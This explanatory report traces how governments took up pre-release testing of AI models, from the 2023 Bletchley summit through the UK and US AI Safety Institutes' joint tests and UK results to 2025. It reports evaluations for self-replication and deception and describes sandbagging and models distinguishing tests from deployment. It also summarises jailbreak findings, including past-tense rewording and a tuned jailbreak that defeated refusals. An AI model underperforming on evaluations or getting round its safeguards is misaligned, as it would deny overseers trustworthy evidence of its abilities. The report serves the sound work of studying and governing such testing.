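# How governments adopted AI model testing, from the Bletchley summit to 2025

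## What it means to test a model for danger before release

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its release, whether by the developer, an outside body or a government. Governments are most interested in tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or escape the control of the people running it. In early 2023, such testing was a research proposal that evaluators had tried on a few models. By the end of 2025, governments had written versions of it into summit pledges, a European code of practice and a Californian law.

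Such tests are needed because nobody individually programs the abilities of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model acquires its abilities in training, and its developer often learns what it can do only by trying it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that a company could therefore end up with a model skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without having sought any of these. They worried most about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, because such models can do more and researchers understand them less.

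### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A tester might give the model a command line and see whether it can break into a server with a known flaw.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. For example, a tester might set a bookkeeping task that has no honest solution and watch whether the model admits it can't complete the task or invents the figures. A model may have an ability that it tends not to use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, so it is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. Shevlane and colleagues, who called these tests "alignment evaluations", expected them to be harder to build than tests of ability. If a chatbot says it does not mind being shut down, that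 is poor evidence of how it would behave with a real chance to prevent it, so testers have to cover a very wide range of situations.

Safeguard testing examines the measures that reduce risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. The simplest test is to reword a request that the model refuses and ask again. Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round refusal training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

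Testers try to measure a model's capabilities without interference from its refusals, but they test its safeguards with every protection switched on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) separates the two tests and explains that capabilities hidden by refusals matter because anyone who stole the model's weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

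Testers use red-teaming for both purposes. A group acts as an adversary and looks for weaknesses, changing its approach as it learns how the model responds. For instance, virologists might spend several days trying to get a usable weapons protocol out of a chatbot. This flexibility makes the results hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. They also note that finding no weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

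A human uplift study compares what people can do with a model's help with what others can do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading chatbots, with the developers' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Only nine people completed the core sequence of three tasks, four with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%).

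That is less reassuring than it looks, because with only nine completions in all, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The chatbot group did better in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance (0.74) to a substantial help (2.62). The trial also used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since followed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer, a design that is easier to run but leaves out hands-on laboratory work.

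### Capability, risk and harm

Models of that generation were already beating experts on written biology tests, yet novices who used them made barely more progress in the lab than novices without them. This is partly because a capability is only the first of several steps that lead to harm. Harm is the resulting damage, such as deaths or a hospital losing access to its records. The usual definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

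A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus has a capability. For an attack to follow, somebody has to want one, get the explanation past the safeguards, obtain materials, do the work correctly and release the product before anyone intervenes. Very roughly:

probability of an attack = probability that someone tries × probability that the attempt succeeds

A capability evaluation helps estimate only one part of the risk, the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds, and it gives only partial evidence about that. Some attempts would succeed with textbooks and a search engine alone, so the evaluation needs to estimate how much the model raises that chance. Anthropic's policy accordingly measures added danger against that baseline. An uplift study estimates this increase better than a written test can, but neither measures how many people would try.

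Developers nevertheless set most of their limits in terms of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies did not seem to state what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Companies commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can test a model but have no comparable test for how many people would misuse it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a risk model covering every scenario as extremely difficult to develop. Capability scores can mislead in either direction. A model with a high score may add little danger if the real obstacle is laboratory skill, and one with a modest score may add a good deal if millions of people have access to it.

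### What a result proves

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, once testers have ruled out a false success. For example, a model that breaks into a test server can break into at least that server. A success may be false because the model saw the answers in training or found a shortcut unrelated to the skill being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so scores can overstate a model's ability.

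A model's failure on a test proves much less than its success would. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it, and a test observes only performance. A model that fails may have lacked a tool it needed or refused the task, or testers may not yet have found the right way to prompt it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it markedly better. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, and a low score can result from weak elicitation as easily as from a weak model.

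Let C be the best score the model could reach with any elicitation, S the score testers obtained, and T a risk threshold, the level set in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Leaving aside false successes and random error, S cannot exceed C, so if S reaches T, C does too. If S falls below T, C may still reach it. To rule that out, testers must justify a margin m, at least as large as any gain from better elicitation, and show that S + m is still below T.

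Real figures show how much this can matter. METR (2024), a non-profit evaluator formerly known as ARC Evals, ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration and question-answering. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold at 35% of tasks solved. (METR set none, and the tasks were not a test of dangerous abilities.)

| What METR tested | Tasks solved | Against a threshold of 35% |
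|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before any further training, basic tools | 5% | below |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic tools | 30% | below |
| The same release with more tools and a second model choosing the best of eight possible actions at each step | 38% | above |

All three rows use the same underlying model. A tester who stopped at the first row would have reported it as far from the line. The gain from 30% to 38% is less certain, because each figure has an uncertainty of about six points and METR did not find the difference statistically significant. But a tester who measured 30% and allowed a margin of eight points would have reported that the model might have crossed the line, without building the better tools. METR recommended margins for this purpose. It also found the small final gain mildly encouraging, because it suggested that once a developer has competently trained a model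 to act on its own, outsiders may find it hard to improve the model dramatically. METR called the evidence inconclusive and expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

Better tools do not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed as a theoretical possibility that a model could know it was being tested and behave accordingly. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues cited experiments in which models underperformed on evaluations, and reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

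Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes when a test that finds no dangerous capability counts as evidence of safety. Every test uses a stand-in for the real danger, such as hired experts in place of criminals, or a model deliberately built to behave badly in place of one that might be hiding its skills. The result limits the risk only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it replaces. This condition is hard to meet, and it can stop holding if someone invents a better technique after the test. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what these models can do. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), another developer treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

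### From a result to a decision

Governments took an interest in testing because someone could act on the results. In outline, a developer names a risk, tests the model for abilities that would contribute to it, compares the results with a risk threshold, and then releases the model, adds safeguards or stops. The developer repeats the process when the model changes or users find new uses for it.

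Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first in which a company committed itself to the whole cycle of thresholds, tests and responses. Such documents are now generally known as safety frameworks, and more companies promised them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic named two sources of catastrophe: misuse, above all for weapons, and models that act and copy themselves without human control. One threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks representing early signs of self-replication.

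The company also tried to account for the possibility that a model would become dangerous between tests. It would test each time "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for improvements in technique, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute that worried it. A model that came just short of triggering a warning in one round could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the worrying level.

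If a model's test results reached the warning level, Anthropic would strengthen protection of the model's weights before continuing training, or pause training if that protection was not ready. It would release the model only if expert red-teamers also failed to get seriously useful help from it while its safeguards were on.

After a pause, the company could conclude that its test had been too cautious, write a new one and carry on. Forbidding this would be odd when the tests are so crude, but allowing it leaves the developer to judge its own tests. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that in a mature system an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

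### Proposals and first commitments, 2023

Nearly all of this dates from a few months in 2023. ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread on their own before their wider release. In May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes turned such experiments into a general scheme in which test results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

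The US government began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies accepted those in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and eight more had joined by 12 September, when the White House (2023) announced the second group. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, tool use, self-replication, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", and to publish reports on their evaluations. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. They set no threshold and did not require companies to withhold a model that did badly. Anthropic's policy, which followed a week after the September announcement, included both, but applied only to Anthropic. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said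 it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their red-team results to the government. Until officials set a better definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run, but the reporting clause did not require them to run tests or act on the results. A model with the dangerous abilities listed in the order was covered even if safeguards kept users from using them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January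 2025. His own order of June 2026 returned to pre-release review on a voluntary basis, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

The White House commitments listed both racial bias and self-replicating software, combining the concerns of two groups of researchers who mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an "AI safety" camp that has stressed technical reliability, keeping a model's behaviour in line with human intentions, and long-term threats to humanity's existence. The "AI ethics" camp has stressed fairness, accountability, transparency and the harm that automated systems do to people now. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that effects on work and the environment, and ways of giving affected people a say, are much more prominent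 in the ethics literature, while attempts to read a model's inner workings or make it unlearn dangerous knowledge belong to the safety side. In *Mind the Gap!*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers shows that each group keeps largely to itself. Many researchers fit neither label, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which uses the two names for convenience, warns against attributing the split to money and rivalry alone. When the British and American governments renamed their testing institutes in 2025, much of the argument was about whether government testers should still cover bias and discrimination.

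## Testing by governments: the Bletchley statement of November 2023

Three days after Biden signed his order, ten governments, the European Union and the leading AI companies endorsed a statement on testing AI models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had invited them to the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023.

The summit produced two main texts. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed a general declaration on the risks of AI, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments met AI companies, and Britain, as chair, published its account of what they had agreed as *Safety Testing* (2023).

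| Backers | Declaration, 1 November | Statement on testing, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States; the European Union | yes | yes |
| Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates | yes | no |
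| Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI | no | yes |

New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024. The organisers usually spoke of nine companies, because they counted Google and Google DeepMind as one.

The Declaration deals with testing only in general terms. Its signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure harmful capabilities. They also put "tools for safety testing" and public-sector expertise on their agenda. A plan for governments to test models before release appeared only in the second text, which China did not endorse.

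*At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks*, a news-agency report carried by NDTV, said China was absent from the entire second day. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, corrected this when MPs questioned him on 8 November, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said a Chinese minister had attended a separate session that day, and there had been no dispute about testing because Britain had never meant to include China in that discussion. He said Chinese and western AI companies served separate markets, and he thought such intrusive testing needed countries with shared values and a history of cooperation on security.

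### The statement, clause by clause

The participants began the statement on testing by recognising the importance of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They then agreed that it was critical for new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". They did not specify in this clause who should assess them.

The next clause gives developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" of their own models and to find technical ways of reducing the risks. Businesses that build products on a model, and the people who use those products, share responsibility for using the model safely.

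In the third clause, governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". A government could fulfil this role by making sure that a private evaluator tested the models, without testing any itself. The role covered models "developed within their countries", which in 2023 meant mostly the United States, though Google DeepMind was based in London and Mistral in Paris. Governments would act within their existing laws, so the clause gave them no new powers. A country where people used a model developed elsewhere was still responsible for protecting them, but it gained no right to have the model tested.

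Under the statement, external tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially those affecting national security, the safety of the population and "significant societal harms". The case for government testers is clearest for national security. Clifford told MPs that private companies cannot adequately test for the most extreme cyber and biological threats because they do not know enough about them. Societal harms fit less easily because the statement mentions only capabilities. Finding out whether a model gives worse advice to poorer people, for example, requires a propensity evaluation.

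The other clauses are plans for governments to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results with other countries where the model would be available, if they could do so safely and appropriately. The governments did not promise to publish anything. They also planned to exchange staff, work towards common methods and, "in due course", develop shared standards.

The statement gives governments no right of access to a model, and the word "access" does not appear in it. Clifford nevertheless told MPs that in the statement the companies had agreed to provide access for testing before release. The closest thing to such a promise is in a separate document, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which says companies agreed to "support" independent testing of their next models.

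The statement sets no deadline for the companies. Its only timetable is Britain's own aim of having its new testing institute ready for the models expected in 2024. It also sets no minimum test, such as a list of dangerous abilities to check or a required amount of elicitation. Biden's order used a computing power threshold to identify the models it covered, whereas the Bletchley statement applies to an undefined "next generation". After a bad result, the developer does not have to delay the release, add safeguards or even reply.

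According to the Chair's Summary, some participants wanted to go further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until proved safe, which would create "gates" that a model had to pass before release. Participants also discussed having governments test models early in a training run, but they left all of these ideas to later summits.

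### How ministers and the press described it

Ministers described the result in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. The Chair's Summary described the governments' role, which was to make sure that external evaluations happened, as "state-led testing". A week later, ministers told MPs and peers of "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

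Some newspapers and trade publications accepted this account. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* said that the British government would test new models before their release, which the statement does not promise. BioWorld's *Companies agree to work with governments to test AI models* called it a "landmark agreement" in its own words. The Press Association report in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) was more careful and called the agreement non-binding, but only some way below the headline.

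Clifford also called the statement a landmark agreement when he spoke to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When the MP Dawn Butler pressed him, he agreed that it was not a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

The grander description had some basis. Nine competing companies had publicly accepted, in front of governments that might one day regulate them, that outsiders should test their models. But Sunak exaggerated how new this was when he told the summit that, until then, only the companies themselves had tested new models. ARC Evals, an outside body, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a generally scornful assessment from the Lowy Institute in Australia, conceded that the testing agreement could have more substance than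 the Declaration if the companies really cooperated. They did let government testers try some later models before release, on varying terms.

Sunak stayed with voluntary measures because he wanted testing to supply the evidence for any later law. A week before the summit, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported. At his closing press conference, he said that binding requirements would probably be necessary in the end, but that they should rest on evidence from testing, according to LBC.

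A developer who can refuse a test can also keep the evidence it would provide from the government. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, raised a similar worry in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". UKTN (2023) reported that on the same day the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release.

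### From taskforce to institute

Britain already had a small team of government testers. In April 2023 ministers had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the broadly trained models on which developers build many products. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a body with an initial budget of £100 million, based on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic.

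The taskforce was meant to help Britain adopt AI as well as study its dangers. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its work on evaluating risk. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". It also reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it "deep model access".

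On 2 November the taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Hogarth stayed as chair, and the research team continued its work on evaluations at the institute. The taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science and technology department. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out these arrangements.

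The paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to evaluate models, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or large disinformation campaigns.
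- **Societal impacts:** biased answers, discrimination, manipulation, psychological and privacy harms, and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack, and how secure its weights are.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself, or adapt when they try to intervene.

The AI Safety Institute's programme was broader than the capability tests in the Bletchley statement. Its societal work needed a different method because much of it would use data and incident reports from models already on the market. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding paper defined safety just as broadly, including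 social and economic harm. It defined security more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from attack. The institute worked on both until ministers changed its name and remit in 2025.

Despite this range, the institute had little power. It was not a regulator, and it depended on the companies for access. It would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The founding paper said that an evaluation was not "a pass/fail test" and set no conditions for release. Part of the reason was scientific. The paper expressed doubt that evaluations could fully reveal a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked.

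### What counts as a test?

Suppose a developer lets the institute test a nearly finished model for three days before release. This counts as external evaluation before deployment under the Bletchley statement, which sets no minimum length and doesn't specify which version testers should see. If the testers found a dangerous ability, the finding would matter as much as one from a longer test, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model had none, because three days is little time to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, and Clifford expected commercial pressure to make such long delays harder to repeat. The developer might also keep training the model after the testers left, so their results would describe a slightly different model from the one released.

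The kind of access matters as well as the length. Clifford held that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. For a chatbot, testers could use the chat window. If users could train the model further, testers should be able to do so too, and if the developer planned to publish the weights, testers needed them too. Britain was not asking for the weights of other models at that stage, because Clifford believed this kind of testing did not require them.

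Clifford's principle works well for ordinary misuse, since a criminal with a subscription gets the same refusals as the tester, but it works badly for theft of the model, because a thief could remove the refusals and uncover abilities that a tester with only the chat window might never see. Clifford thought many companies would consider his minimum too low.

If testers found that a model could plan a serious cyberattack and the developer released it unchanged, the developer would not have broken any term of the statement, and the test would count as an evaluation by the institute's own definition. The test could still be useful, because the government could warn the people who defend hospitals and power stations, and the developer might fix the problem later. The founding paper also mentions processes, still in development, for companies to take action when governments identified risks. But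 the government would have gained information without any control over the release. If the developer had a policy like Anthropic's, the result might force a delay, but only because the company had bound itself. The "gates" that some participants wanted would have given governments the power to force a delay.

The value of testing a model after release is also uncertain. According to NDTV, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers had to act quickly when problems appeared. This is a good argument for continuing to test a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can change or withdraw. The argument is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, as with those of Mistral, because the developer cannot take the copies back and only a test before release can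 keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

### Frontier risks and present harms

Before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak calling it "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation. They objected that the meeting was closed, that it focused on remote risks from frontier AI, and that the companies building the technology were helping to shape the rules. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their examples of harm "in the here and now": an algorithm that fires a worker, a lender that judges an applicant by postcode, and discredited software for predicting crime.

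Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) made a similar complaint, that talk of "existential threats" was drawing attention away from the people AI was already hurting most. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected in July to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. He was responding to four leading developers, who had defined frontier models as those that exceeded the best then available. The British government's definition also included models that matched the best, which met part of his objection, but it still left out the simpler systems behind most of the letter's examples.

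The organisers had explained in the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that they would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these risks needed a new international discussion. They also considered bias, misinformation and job losses serious, but said that other international bodies and national governments were already working on them.

After the summit, the organisers also denied leaving these subjects out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records that Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a round table that covered elections, crime and global inequality. Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, and that government researchers had shown delegates a model giving less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science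 department, thought the split between present and future risks had been "massively oversold".

This answers the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but not the complaint about priorities. Clifford acknowledged that the focus had been on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues. Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, also challenged the claim that Britain was dealing with other harms at home. He pointed out that the British scheme for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian replied that existing regulators were already acting and that the government had no current plans for an AI law.

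Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the summit worthwhile but shared some of the critics' worry. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind years of theft and disruption. He feared AI policy could repeat the mistake. The comparison is a fair warning about how governments divide their effort, but it doesn't show whether the new danger is real, and finding that out was one of the reasons for having an institute.

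## What government testers did and what they found

After the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that the companies there had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology, UKTN reported. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before releasing them, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

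Politico may have missed some tests. One commentator wrote that people at the institute and at one of the companies had privately called the article very wrong. Companies also rarely discuss unreleased models. Even if Politico was right, nobody had broken the loose terms of the Bletchley statement.

### Access by agreement

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, whose committee had questioned the summit's organisers, asked the technology secretary whether the institute had seen models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed them on request (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). In May his committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute lacked access. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, summarise the findings and say what developers had changed as a result, Computer Weekly reported. According to Wired-Gov's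 summary, the committee reasoned that if nobody can follow how a model reaches an answer, governments need stronger tests of the answers themselves.

Access improved that summer. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June, two months after Clark's remark to Politico. In August US AISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to work with UK AISI on feedback to both companies. Clark now called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI has since made an agreement with Anthropic and a further research agreement with Google DeepMind. It now offers recruits "priority access to top models".

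Testing still depends on the companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective, but they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and that its access has been under threat. The Labour Party promised in 2023 to make such tests compulsory, but it has governed since July 2024 without giving the institute that power. Because the institute needs the companies' permission to test their models, it has an obvious reason not to embarrass them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

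### Two joint tests from 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The scores are out of date because current models are far more capable, but the reports describe in unusual detail how government testers worked.

Both institutes had access to each model for a limited period before its release. Staff first ran practice tasks and checked the results to find faults in their own setup. They corrected the prompts and tools, ran the full tests, and gave the developer their initial findings before release. For many tasks, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, then repeatedly ran the command it proposed on an isolated computer and returned the output, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

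They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The figures below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the technical reports behind them.

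| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
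| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Testers counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. Experts graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

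The American challenges came from public competitions, and the human baseline for each was the time the first team took to solve it. None of the five models in the o1 test solved any challenge that had taken that team longer than 75 minutes. US AISI scored the machine-learning tasks on a scale where 0% was the unimproved model's result and 100% was the best human result.

Small differences in the table mean little. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks in the first test and 46% as a comparison model in the second. With only 13 or 14 tasks at that level, one extra success moves the score by seven or eight points. On the machine-learning tasks, the same model scored 57% in the first test, but no comparison model in the second scored above 49%. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the opening summary of their o1 report but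 36% in the detailed results, and NIST's page also lists 36%.

UK AISI did not publish its biology results, so those available come only from US AISI. It used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks with baseline scores from experts with PhD-level training. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning DNA, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables, and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it could run bioinformatics software. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on everything but tables, but it matched them on cloning when testers took the most common of its 20 answers.

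US AISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. The model's scores mostly fell, which suggests that some of its success came from eliminating wrong options. None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons, and US AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's biology abilities translated into real risk.

Safeguard testing, which covered only the upgraded Sonnet, produced the worst results. UK AISI used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, that it had tuned against the June version and did not adjust for the new one. The new version complied with 77.8% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. When the model worked as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) concluded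 that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers, and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Weak safeguards matter less when a model's abilities are modest, and this one failed most apprentice-level hacking tasks.

The institutes warned against taking the results of either test as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the models. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Testers added ways for it to recover from errors, but UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

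Specialists from the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency reviewed the hacking transcripts from the o1 test, bringing the government expertise that Clifford had said companies lacked. But most of the published American scores came from public benchmarks that a private evaluator could also have run, and the British biology findings stayed unpublished. OpenAI mentioned the government test in its safety document for o1 but left out the results.

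### Two years of British results

UK AISI kept most of its work out of public view for two years. It shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public overview and drew on tests of more than 30 models.

| What UK AISI tested | Earlier models | 2025 models |
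|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

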